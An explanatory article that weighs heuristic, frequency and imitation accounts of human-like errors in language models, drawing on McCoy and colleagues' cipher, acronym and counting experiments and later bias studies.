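# Training-text frequency as an explanation for human-looking biases in language models

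## Two explanations for human-looking errors

Some mistakes made by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble mistakes that psychologists had already documented in people, such as ignoring relevant statistics or giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Many researchers explain the resemblance by saying that models, like people, use heuristics, or mental shortcuts. A rival explanation is that models learn by predicting text from very large collections, so they may favour answers, questions and tasks that were common in that text, and some of the resulting errors happen to look human.

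GPT-4 made an error on an arithmetic puzzle that fits both explanations. A pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, and the pen is $2 cheaper than the pencil. What does the pen cost? In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave this puzzle to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with two different prompts. When told to answer first and explain second, GPT-4 answered $1.25. When told to reason first, it gave the correct answer, $0.25. In the explanation that followed its wrong answer, GPT-4 set up the right equation and solved it to get $2.25 for the pencil, but then wrote that 2.25 − 2 = 1.25, which matched the answer it had already given.

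On the heuristic reading, $1.25 is a hasty answer that deliberation corrects, since halving the $2.50 total is easier than solving an equation. On the frequency reading, even splits between two items are common in text, so $1.25 was a likely continuation until the written-out algebra made another one likelier. Both readings are guesses after the fact. McCoy and colleagues offered neither reading. They used the puzzle to illustrate the simpler point that a model cannot change text it has already produced, so an early slip stays and the later text builds on it. People typically get puzzles of this kind wrong in a different way, by subtracting one number from the other, which here gives $0.50.

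### Heuristics and biases in people

That human slip is best known from an older puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002), reports that almost everyone is first tempted to say 10 cents because $1.10 divides naturally into $1 and 10 cents. Many people give in to that temptation, and 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got the puzzle wrong.

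The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had built a research programme on errors of this sort. In *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974), they wrote that people judge uncertain matters using a few heuristics that simplify the task. These heuristics are usually useful but sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors". People using representativeness judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely that person resembles its stereotype. People using availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In adjustment from an anchor, people start from an initial number and move away from it. Kahneman later gave a general account, called attribute substitution, in which people faced with a question that is hard to assess answer an easier one instead.

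A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments from a stated norm, such as logic or probability theory. Anyone with an answer key can observe it. A heuristic is a procedure proposed as the cause of that pattern, and someone has to infer it. For people, the inference has support beyond the wrong answers. Kahneman noted that the heuristic account also predicts which judgments should be slow and which should get worse while a person is holding digits in memory.

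One classic bias is the opposite of what a preference for frequent text would produce. Tversky and Kahneman described experiments in which people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some people were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times higher in the first case. People gave essentially the same judgments in both cases, so they gave too little weight to how common engineers were. A model with a frequency prior, meaning a tendency to favour what was common in its training text before taking the evidence in the prompt into account, errs by giving too much weight to how common something is. Frequency in text can also differ from frequency in the population. For example, farmers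 can outnumber librarians in the population without outnumbering them in descriptions of shy, tidy men.

### Psychologists' tests given to language models

Tests like these are short written scenarios, so they need almost no adaptation for a program that completes text. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, were among the first to try this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve well-known scenarios. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its other six answers were mistakes that people commonly make, including 10 cents for the ball.

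GPT-3's answers to those twelve scenarios could have come from a participant in a psychology experiment. Binz and Schulz rejected that conclusion for two reasons. First, the scenarios were famous, so GPT-3's training text probably included them or something similar. Second, small changes to the scenarios produced answers that a person would be unlikely to give. In one scenario, 15% of a city's taxis are blue and 85% are green. When asked for the probability that a taxi in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%.

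The approach has since grown into a field. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Machine Psychology* and identified controls as the main difficulty, because a human-looking answer is evidence of a human-like process only if the experiment rules out other ways of arriving at that answer. They also noted that the human-like biases of earlier models had largely disappeared in newer ones, either because the models reasoned better or because the tests had leaked into the training text. In June 2026, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) reported in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* that the classic tests no longer trigger the old errors in the latest commercial models. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 results therefore don't describe these models, but the question behind them is still open, because current models still make errors on the same kinds of problem when the problems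 are disguised.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

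P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If a model gives "ten" a probability of 0.6 after some question, and then gives "cents" 0.9, the answer "ten cents" has a probability of 0.54.

The probabilities come mostly from pretraining, the first and longest training phase. The model receives stretches of text and predicts each next token. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next more probable. GPT-3 had 175 billion of these numbers and was trained on hundreds of billions of words. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so it also makes false statements more probable when many people have written them.

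A language model assigns probabilities to sentences that nobody has written by generalizing from its training text, not by looking up counts. "Common in the training text" therefore has to include wording that only resembles something common, which makes the frequency explanation more plausible but also harder to state precisely.

After pretraining, developers train models further on instructions, human preferences or reasoning problems. McCoy and colleagues left this post-training out of their analysis, conjecturing that pretraining probably did more to shape a model's basic nature because it was so much longer. That was a reasonable assumption about the models of 2023, but it is less safe now that developers train models extensively on reasoning.

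This helps explain the two answers to the pen-and-pencil puzzle. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. When GPT-4 wrote the answer first, its input contained only the question. When it wrote the reasoning first, its input also contained the line "P = 2.25 − 2", which makes 0.25 a very likely continuation. Researchers call such written intermediate steps a chain of thought.

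### Shortcut, frequency and imitation

When someone writes that a language model "shows a human bias", they may have any of three claims in mind.

According to the shortcut claim, the model runs a procedure like a person's heuristic, replacing a hard question with an easier one. If so, its wrong answers should depend on the numbers in the problem. If two items cost $3.40 together and one costs $1.30 more than the other, the cheaper one costs $1.05, but the shortcut of subtracting $1.30 from $3.40 gives $2.10. A model that runs this shortcut should answer $2.10 whether or not that amount is common in text. It should also make the same mistake when the problem replaces the usual bat and ball with two objects that no puzzle has mentioned.

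The frequency explanation is that the model favors text that was common in training. There is a Bayesian argument for why a text predictor would do this. If so, its wrong answers should be familiar ones, even where the familiar answer makes no sense. Binz and Schulz changed the bat-and-ball puzzle so that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, and GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost $0.10. This looks like recitation, though a hurried human reader might also take the second "bat" for a misprint.

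A stronger example comes from Avena and colleagues, who altered the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that does not hide it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, but most people feel that it makes no difference. In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other sheep, and the host opens a door to show the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host was bound to show the ordinary one; if it hides the car, the host would have done so only half the time. The odds are therefore two to one in favour of staying. Several models said to switch, which is the correct and much-repeated answer to the classic puzzle, whereas the typical human mistake would be to say that switching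 makes no difference. This is a single problem, and one could also call treating a puzzle as the one it resembles a shortcut, though it is not the shortcut that people take.

The imitation claim is that models reproduce biased reasoning because people wrote biased reasoning down. Researchers often assume this without arguing for it. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, for example, reason that biases affect what people write, so models can inherit them in training. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, looked for imitation directly in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024. In one study, the prompt described two currencies of equal value and reported that people chose 12 units of one over 11 of the other. People would choose the larger amount whichever currency it was in, so their choice isn't evidence that they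 prefer that currency. Both models still went on to favour the currency people had chosen.

In another study, the models read the abstract of a scientific paper on loss aversion and then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets. Yechiam and Tarabeih summarized the choices as λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, where 1 means no bias. Without an abstract, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09. Its λ rose to 1.79 after it read an abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people (a λ of 1.96), and was 1.04 after one reporting almost none (1.07). Qwen's λ moved the same way but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. The papers presented loss aversion as a bias, but this made no difference.

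These experiments show that models can readily copy a bias described to them. They are weaker evidence about where a model's own biases come from, because the descriptions were in the prompt rather than the training text. In the loss-aversion study, the prompt also told the models to use only the information provided, so part of the effect comes from following instructions.

The frequency and imitation explanations are easy to confuse because both trace an error to the training text. Imitation requires people to have made the mistake, or at least described it. Under the frequency explanation, a correct solution repeated often enough will lead a model to give it even where it no longer applies, as in the altered Monty Hall problem. When the popular mistake is also the most common text, both explanations predict the same answer, and only an altered version of the question can distinguish them.

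### Why the difference matters

The shortcut claim predicts errors on problems with a tempting wrong answer, while the frequency claim predicts errors on problems with unusual wording or unusual answers, tempting or not. Avena and colleagues report results that fit each claim. Their models averaged 0.96 on 50 standard probability exercises and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones, which suggests that temptation matters. Accuracy on well-known paradoxes also fell by more than 20% when a new story disguised the same mathematics, which suggests that familiarity matters. The first comparison doesn't isolate temptation, however, because the counterintuitive problems were also less familiar. The standard exercises came from a widely used textbook, while the researchers had deliberately reworded the counterintuitive problems that came from well-known sources.

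The right remedy also depends on the cause. If models share people's shortcuts, remedies that work on people should also work on models, but the results are mixed. Sumita and colleagues tested two remedies from crowdsourcing on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Naming the bias and asking the model to watch for it helped. Asking for the answer that most people would give did little overall, and it raised the share of comparisons in which GPT-3.5 consistently sided with a stated majority from 0.52 to 0.96. Yechiam and Tarabeih had some success with another human remedy, considering several choices together. When GPT-4o answered all the bets at once, the reported human behaviour swayed it only where gain and loss were equal, so that copying cost nothing. None of these remedies would obviously help against a frequency prior, for which more training on rare cases or a more familiar wording of the question would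 be more natural things to try.

The difference between the two explanations perhaps matters most to researchers who use models in place of human subjects, prompting them to answer as members of various social groups. A simulated experiment might predict how people will behave in a new situation if models share people's shortcuts. But if models favour common text, they may match people on published scenarios and not on new ones, as GPT-3 did. Tests written for people are poorly suited to catching this because, as McCoy and colleagues pointed out, a question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, and such tests look mainly for the wrong answers that people give. If models imitate their training text, a simulated study of loss aversion may only repeat what earlier papers reported, whether or not those findings were sound. When Yechiam and Tarabeih described a made-up betting experiment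 to their two models, a version with 43 participants shifted the models' choices about as much as one with 10,583.

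## Why a text predictor favours frequent answers

McCoy and colleagues reached the frequency explanation by starting from the problem a model is trained to solve. They asked what a solution to that problem would be like, then picked tasks on which such a solution should fail, rather than collecting errors and looking for a pattern. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal, and take it from cognitive science, where researchers already used it to study minds. One of their examples comes from biology. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, while the scrub jay depends much less on buried food. The nutcracker does better on tests of spatial memory, as someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have guessed.

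For a language model, the problem has three parts: the training task (predicting the next word), the training text (mostly from the Internet) and the machinery (a neural network). Outsiders know all three in outline even when a company keeps the model secret. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the training task because people wrote it down, whereas nobody designed the procedures that the network ends up using. McCoy and colleagues describe their method as studying the process that produced a model instead of the finished model. They expect trouble wherever the use of a model differs from its training, much as people get back pain because they walk upright on a spine that evolved for four legs.

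### The argument from Bayes' rule

The running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The best-known version online is rot-13, which uses a shift of 13. People on puzzle forums use it to hide spoilers. Decoding is deterministic, meaning each coded message has exactly one correct decoding.

Suppose that the model's job is to find the output with the highest probability given the input. Bayes' rule rewrites that probability:

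P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The input is the same whichever output is under consideration, so dividing by P(input) cannot change which output comes first. The best output is therefore the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is the likelihood, which measures how well the input fits a given output. When decoding a cipher, it is the probability of seeing this coded message if that output were the original. The second factor is the prior, which is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input.

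The prior should affect a prediction when several outputs fit. After "I wrote a", both "letter" and "waffle" are possible, but a good predictor gives "letter" a much higher probability. The prior should have no effect on decoding a cipher, because every wrong decoding has a likelihood of zero, and zero times any prior is zero. A perfect predictor would therefore decode enciphered gibberish as accurately as an enciphered news report.

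A real model only estimates the likelihood from a finite amount of text, and neural networks rarely produce a probability of exactly zero. If a wrong decoding has even a small positive likelihood, a large enough prior will make it more probable under the model than the right one.

### "Owl" and "own"

To see whether this happens, McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similarly spelled word that was grammatical but unlikely. One result was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja", which differ by one letter. GPT-4 decoded the sentence with "own" at the end. Replacing a correct but unlikely answer with a similar, likelier one is called regularization.

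Some invented numbers show how the error can come about. Say that GPT-4's estimate of the likelihood is quite good, with 0.9 for "owl" and only 0.05 for "own". Say also that "own" has a prior of 0.02 at the end of such a sentence and "owl" a prior of 0.0002. Then:

- "owl": 0.9 × 0.0002 = 0.00018
- "own": 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

If these are the only two candidates, "own" gets 0.001 / 0.00118, or about 85% of the probability, even though the coded letters fit "owl" 18 times better. McCoy and colleagues had their models take the most probable token at each step, so the output would be "own" every time.

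The correct word wins only if its product is the larger one, which rearranges to

P(input | "owl") / P(input | "own") > P("own") / P("owl")

The right-hand side is 0.02 / 0.0002 = 100, so a likelihood ratio of 18 is too small. The next table keeps the two priors fixed and changes only how well the model has learned the cipher.

| How well the model has learned the cipher (invented) | Likelihood of "owl" | Likelihood of "own" | Ratio | Share of probability for "own" |
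|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0% |
| Well | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 10% |
| Partly | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 85% |
| Barely | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 99% |

So the prior should matter most on the tasks a model has learned worst. In the extreme case, all outputs seem to fit the input about equally well, so the prior alone determines the answer, which should be some very common piece of text.

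GPT-4's attempts at rot-10, a rarely used shift, look like that extreme case. Given a coded sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Other answers included a well-known motivational saying and a variant of the quick brown fox sentence. McCoy and colleagues found that correcting a rot-10 answer took 68 single-character changes on average, compared with about 3 for rot-13.

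The prior does not explain every error. In rot-2, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into a sentence that began "This decryption was engineered". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", so a preference for common words would have favoured "decision". McCoy and colleagues attribute the error to the instructions, which were about ciphers and so made related words more likely. The error still results from text prediction, but it comes from the context rather than overall word frequency.

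### Rare tasks and rare questions

The argument so far concerns output probability. McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks and, sometimes, on rare inputs. Their 2023 preprint gave a separate informal reason for each. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), attributes both effects to noise in the estimated likelihood.

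Task frequency is how often examples of a task appear in the training text. Rarer tasks are in lower rows of the table above. Rot-12 is no harder than rot-13, but the training text contains far fewer examples of it, so the model's estimate of which coded text goes with which plain text is rougher. An unlikely answer should therefore reduce accuracy most when the task is also rare.

Input probability affects a model's performance through the particular strings the model saw in training. In rot-13 training messages, the coded form of "time" will appear more often than that of "emit", though the two words use the same letters. A model that had learned the rule would handle both equally well, while one that had partly memorized coded words would do better on "time".

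This is also why McCoy and colleagues expected input effects to be weaker. A rare input hurts accuracy only if the model depends on having been trained on that exact input, and neural networks usually handle new examples that resemble old ones. The prior, by contrast, affects the answer whenever the model has any uncertainty about the output, which is nearly always. New tasks are also harder than new examples of a familiar task, because they require a higher-order kind of generalization. Input probability did have a large effect for birthdays, but this exception fits the reasoning. No rule leads from a person's name to a date of birth, so a model can only have learned the date from text about that person.

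McCoy and colleagues note that any system that models the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts words from left to right, should be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner should do better on common tasks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a related argument about false statements. Well-trained models should produce certain kinds of error, because generating a valid answer is harder than judging whether a given answer is valid. In that analysis, a model could avoid errors by matching its training distribution exactly or by always answering "I don't know", but the second would be useless as a model of text. In both arguments, the mistakes come from fitting the distribution of text imperfectly and do not require a faulty reasoning procedure.

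### What the argument does not claim

McCoy and colleagues expect the model to behave like a system that splits its problem into a likelihood and a prior, because the problem can be split that way. They say in a footnote that this is not meant to describe the network itself, which may produce that behaviour without separate parts for storing priors and computing likelihoods.

They place the claim at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level of analysis, which covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The two levels below it are the algorithmic level, which covers the procedure, and the implementation level, which covers the physical parts. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model can be informative about a system that is only roughly Bayesian, because the differences between the model and the system show what still needs explaining at the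 lower levels.

A heuristic is a procedure, so it belongs to the algorithmic level. In principle, a network could favour frequent answers by running a heuristic, and then the frequency explanation and the heuristic explanation would both be true of it. The two explanations conflict only where they predict different errors.

Psychologists argued over this kind of claim long before language models. Bowers and Davis objected in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities in so many arbitrary ways that Bayesian theories of the mind become unfalsifiable. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the critics had misdescribed what Bayesian models are for and had not tested them against specific alternatives. In *Is That What Bayesians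 Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) summarized that reply as saying that few researchers think the brain actually performs Bayesian computations, and that most use the models as tools for teleological explanation. The work on language models that Griffiths later co-wrote with McCoy takes the same position in a footnote, and the complaint about adjustable priors applies to that work too.

### Keeping the explanation from being circular

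A language model outputs text to which it assigns a high probability. Saying that a model gave an answer because the answer was probable explains nothing if "probable" means probable according to that model, because the same is true of every answer it gives, right or wrong.

The linguistics of reading has the same difficulty in a form that allows a proof. Surprisal theory holds that a word takes effort to read in proportion to its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context, plus a baseline that depends on the context. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, shows that this can't be wrong as it stands. Take any measure of difficulty d for each possible next word, and define a language model by

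q(word | context) = exp(−d(word)) / (sum of exp(−d) over all possible words)

The surprisal of a word under q is then its difficulty plus a constant for that context, as the theory requires. Under mild conditions, the recipe works for any pattern of difficulty, so the theory predicts nothing until someone specifies the language model.

The owl example has the same problem. If GPT-4 had written "oar" at the end of the sentence, one could have assumed a prior for "oar" large enough to produce that answer and attributed the error to frequency.

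Cotterell compares the problem to the slogan "survival of the fittest", which is empty if fitness just means leaving more offspring. Biologists avoided this by treating fitness as a tendency that depends on an organism's body and surroundings, which they can examine without counting offspring. Cotterell argues that for two decades a collection of text gave surprisal theory a similar independent basis, because researchers could estimate word probabilities from it without looking at reading times. This made the theory testable, and researchers then found evidence against it. Beyond a certain size, language models that match text better predict human reading times worse.

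Text is a more natural reference point for a language model than for a human reader, because the model was produced by training on text. McCoy and colleagues used two outside measures of this kind. They scored sentences with GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and counted how often tasks and numbers appear in public text collections such as C4, a large sample of web pages. They could therefore label sentences likely or unlikely before giving them to GPT-4. For "owl", they also predicted the specific wrong answer in advance, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced it more often than the correct one.

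These measures stand in for frequency in GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not released. GPT-2 is also a text predictor, so its scores may share quirks with the models under study. But the measures don't depend on the answers they are supposed to explain, which is the minimum the explanation needs.

Estimating the prior from the model's own behaviour is riskier. One technique, adapted from experiments on people, repeatedly feeds a model's answer to one question into the next until the answers settle into a stable distribution, which researchers take as the prior. This assumes that the model draws its answers at random in proportion to their probability. Cui (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found that under some conditions models answer almost deterministically, even when the software is set to sample, and that the procedure can then produce a "false prior".

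A looser version of the circularity charge says that any finding about a model's text merely restates that models write plausible text. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) answers that next-token prediction explains a mechanism, not the finding. If a model's stated confidence shifts systematically with something the experimenter controls, that pattern needs its own explanation. The same applies to frequency. GPT-4 decodes a rot-13 sentence correctly 51% of the time when the sentence is likely, and 13% of the time when it is not. That difference doesn't follow from the fact that GPT-4 predicts text without the step about imperfect likelihoods.

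### A formal account of frequency-driven shortcuts

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian argument from single words to whole lines of reasoning. In its model, a prompt contains salient cues, called keys, and each key calls up a task, such as recalling a particular fact. A key and its task form a path to an answer. A path's prior is the frequency of the key in the training text multiplied by the frequency of the task given that key.

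Errors can enter at either stage. When someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models say to walk because the short distance is the more familiar cue, even though the person needs to bring the car. The other kind of error can occur when a prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Einstein and Fermi as answers. A model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not" because the link between relativity and Einstein is so common.

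Their main theorem compares a shortcut path with the correct one:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (prior of shortcut path / prior of correct path) × (confidence of shortcut path / confidence of correct path)

Here "confidence" is the probability a path gives to its own answer, and ≳ means "at least approximately". If the shortcut path is more frequent and its confidence is at least as high, the shortcut answer gets the higher probability.

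The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. One of them is that the prompt does not change the relative probability of the two paths. In the owl example, this sets the likelihood ratio to 1, so the prior determines the answer. Hu and colleagues defend the assumption for cases where the two cues have rarely appeared together in training, so that the model has had no chance to learn which cue should override the other.

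A more informative extension in the paper's appendix lets the prompt multiply the weight of each path by any factor between 1/B and B. At best, the evidence multiplies the correct path's weight by B and divides the shortcut's by B, which improves the correct path's relative weight by a factor of B². The shortcut still dominates if it is more than B² times as frequent. For example, if the evidence can at most triple a path's weight or cut it to a third, it can overcome at most a ninefold difference in frequency. This is the owl inequality with B² in place of the likelihood ratio of 18.

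A second theorem gives the model's minimum distance from an ideal predictor. If the model favours the wrong answer by a margin γ and the ideal predictor favours the right answer by γ*, their distributions differ by at least (γ + γ*)/2 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions. With margins of 0.3 and 0.9, the distance is at least 0.6. This bounds the size of the error but does not explain its cause.

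To test the account, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of very similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. One question describes a person who gave a certain lecture, belonged to the Royal Society and never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and offers Edward Witten and Albert Einstein as the options. The study ran four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) at two levels of reasoning effort each. Given only the names, the models got between 2.5% and 37% of the questions wrong. The highest error rate was 3.4% when the prompt included both scientists' profiles.

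The models could often supply the deciding facts when asked for them separately. Claude, at its low setting, correctly answered the yes-or-no questions about both scientists in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Lucky guesses will inflate the 76% somewhat. Even so, lack of knowledge alone seems a poor explanation for many of the errors.

It is less clear whether frequency explains these biases. Hu and colleagues tested the simplest version of that explanation, a preference for famous names, by scoring each scientist's fame from the traffic, length and links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions, yet all eight model settings made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. For example, GPT-5.2 at its high setting erred on 8.2% of them and 13.5% of the others.

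That result goes against a raw frequency prior, though frequency may have two opposing effects here. Models are more likely to output a famous name, but they have also read more about famous people and so are better able to rule them out. The cases where a model got exactly one of the two factual questions right are a somewhat cleaner test, because its own answers did not settle the choice. If models favoured famous names, they should have picked the more famous scientist more than half the time in these cases, but they did so between 45% and 50% of the time.

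Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is tied to particular relations, such as the link between a person and an award or a university. That may be right, but they did not measure how often those links occur in any training text, and they say they cannot identify frequency as the only cause of the errors. Until someone counts the links, their conclusion rests on a prior adjusted after a simpler one failed, a practice Bowers and Davis objected to.

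In their second test, Hu and colleagues gave models 500 everyday questions in the style of the car wash. Error rates ran from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. This test has a different weakness, because they drew the tempting cues from a database of the first words people think of when given another word. A human-like heuristic would also produce answers that come easily to people's minds, so these errors fit the shortcut explanation as well as the frequency one.

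## Unlikely answers and unlikely questions

If the Bayesian argument is right, GPT-4 should do worse on the same task when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. An unlikely question should usually matter less. McCoy and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. The 2024 journal version covers more models and changes some tasks, so the figures here come from the 2023 preprint unless the journal version is named. Both models answered without writing out any reasoning first, and a decoded sentence with one wrong letter counted as a failure.

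### Three sets of sentences

Most of the tasks needed sentences that differed in probability but little else. In June 2023, McCoy and colleagues downloaded the 50 latest articles from Global Voices, an online news service. They scored the sentences with GPT-2 and ranked them by their most surprising token, so a sentence ranked near the top only if none of its tokens was very unexpected. For the high-probability set, they took the first 100 sentences without grammatical errors, unusual names or mentions of violence, death or sex.

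For the medium-probability set, they used another small model, RoBERTa, to replace the words of each sentence one at a time. A replacement had to be improbable but not absurd. It lay outside the group of likeliest words that together made up 90% of RoBERTa's probability, but inside the group that made up 95%. It also had to be as long as the original. From about 20 candidates for each sentence, the researchers chose by hand the least probable one that was still grammatical. To make the low-probability set, they shuffled the medium sentences, keeping only the first and last words in place. One sentence changed like this:

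- **High:** Are they now building a bridge of their own?
- **Medium:** Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?
- **Low:** Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?

GPT-2 assigned the three sets average log probabilities of −58, −86 and −145. All three averaged about 99 characters and 20 tokens. Their rot-13 versions, used as input, were about equally improbable (−303, −305 and −307), so differences in decoding accuracy should come from the probability of the answers.

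The shuffled sentences in the low set are ungrammatical as well as improbable, so comparing the high and low sets mixes the effects of probability and grammar. The medium set avoids this problem. Both models' accuracy rose with probability across the three sets on decoding, reversal and Pig Latin.

### Accuracy on likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues used the sentences in four tasks. The models had to decode rot-13, put reversed words back in order, and translate from Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay". They also had to correct sentences in which every "a", "an" or "the" had changed places with the word after it. In a fifth task, the models had to join the first letters of seven words to spell an eighth.

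| Task | GPT-4, likely answer | GPT-4, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Restoring a reversed sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles back | 83% | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |

A few lines of computer code would score 100% throughout. GPT-4's mistakes tended to make the text more sensible. For example, it translated the Pig Latin for "yet with rust, there may even be another reform" correctly except that it changed "rust" to "trust".

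Acronyms show the smallest difference, but it is the easiest to interpret because grammar plays no part. Every word had seven letters and two tokens, the input words were common, and each condition had 1,000 examples. Only the answer varied, from familiar words such as STOPPED to rare ones such as GAMELIN, which GPT-4 spelled GAMENIL. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell more than GPT-4's, from 39% to 18%. Difficulty with spelling is unlikely to explain these results, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 999 of 1,000 words when McCoy and colleagues tested it, even though models read tokens rather than letters.

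The effect also appears in models from companies other than OpenAI. In the journal version, McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found a significant effect of output probability in all but two cases. Gemini failed every cipher, whether the answer was likely or unlikely, and Claude showed no clear difference between likely and unlikely answers on acronyms.

Article swapping has the largest gap in the table and is the hardest to interpret. The input and the answer contain the same words in nearly the same order, so an unlikely answer always comes with an unlikely question. The two probabilities were too closely correlated for the statistical analysis to separate their effects. McCoy and colleagues dropped input probability from the analysis and ran four versions of the task on the high-probability sentences. The table illustrates each version with the end of one sentence,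 "I will not give up even for a moment".

| Swap each article with | Input | Correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the next word | for a moment | for moment a | 23% | 57% |
| the previous word | for a moment | a for moment | 1% | 5% |
| the next word | a for moment | for a moment | 32% | 62% |
| the previous word | for moment a | for a moment | 65% | 83% |

Both models scored highest when the answer was normal English, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that output probability was mainly responsible. The ranking supports this conclusion, but not strongly. With 100 sentences per version, the difference between GPT-4's 62% and 57% could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's two scores for producing scrambled text, 57% and 5%, differ much more, so the kind of scrambling clearly matters a great deal. This makes the drop from 83% to 2% weaker evidence for the effect of answer probability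 than its size suggests.

### Counting to common numbers

McCoy and colleagues tested the models on counting, where the answers are numbers rather than sentences. They gave the models lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists of each length, and asked how many items each list contained. The items were either different words or one letter repeated. To find out how common each answer was, they counted how often each number appeared in the first billion words of C4, the collection of web pages.

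Long lists are harder to count, and large numbers also tend to be rarer in text, so either size or frequency could explain a decline in accuracy. Accuracy generally followed frequency more closely. When GPT-4 counted words, the absolute rank correlation between its accuracy and the correct number's frequency was 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the number's size. For letters, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.76. GPT-3.5's accuracy also followed frequency more closely, but the difference was small for letters (0.84 and 0.81). In the journal version, which tested only words, accuracy followed frequency more closely than size for four of the five models. Llama 3 was the exception.

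A second test controlled for size. McCoy and colleagues found twelve numbers that were at least twice as common as each of their four nearest neighbours: 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 100. They compared accuracy on these numbers with accuracy on their neighbours. The neighbours of 30, for example, are 28, 29, 31 and 32, which average 30, so neither group had longer lists overall. Both models were much more accurate on the common numbers, whether counting words or letters.

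GPT-4 may have been more accurate on lists of 30 than on lists of 29 without being better at counting them. A model that can only roughly estimate a list's length might answer "30" for anything from 28 to 32. It would then be right on every list of 30 and wrong on lists of 28, 29, 31 and 32, even though its estimates were equally rough. In one published example, GPT-4 answered 30 for a string of 29 letters. The same preference for frequent answers therefore raises accuracy when the correct answer is common and lowers it when the correct answer is rare.

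However, people also prefer round numbers when they guess the size of a crowd, and all twelve of the common numbers are multiples of five. The neighbour test rules out size as the explanation, but it can't distinguish a preference for frequent numbers from one for round numbers. The two preferences may even have a common origin, since rounding is part of the reason people write round numbers often.

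### Predicting the wrong answer

Low accuracy on unlikely answers shows that they are hard, but not why. A more demanding test is to predict which wrong answer a model will give. The sentence that ended in "owl" came from such a test. The test used all 100 high-probability sentences, and each altered word differed from the original by at most two added, deleted or replaced letters. The prediction was that models would restore the original word.

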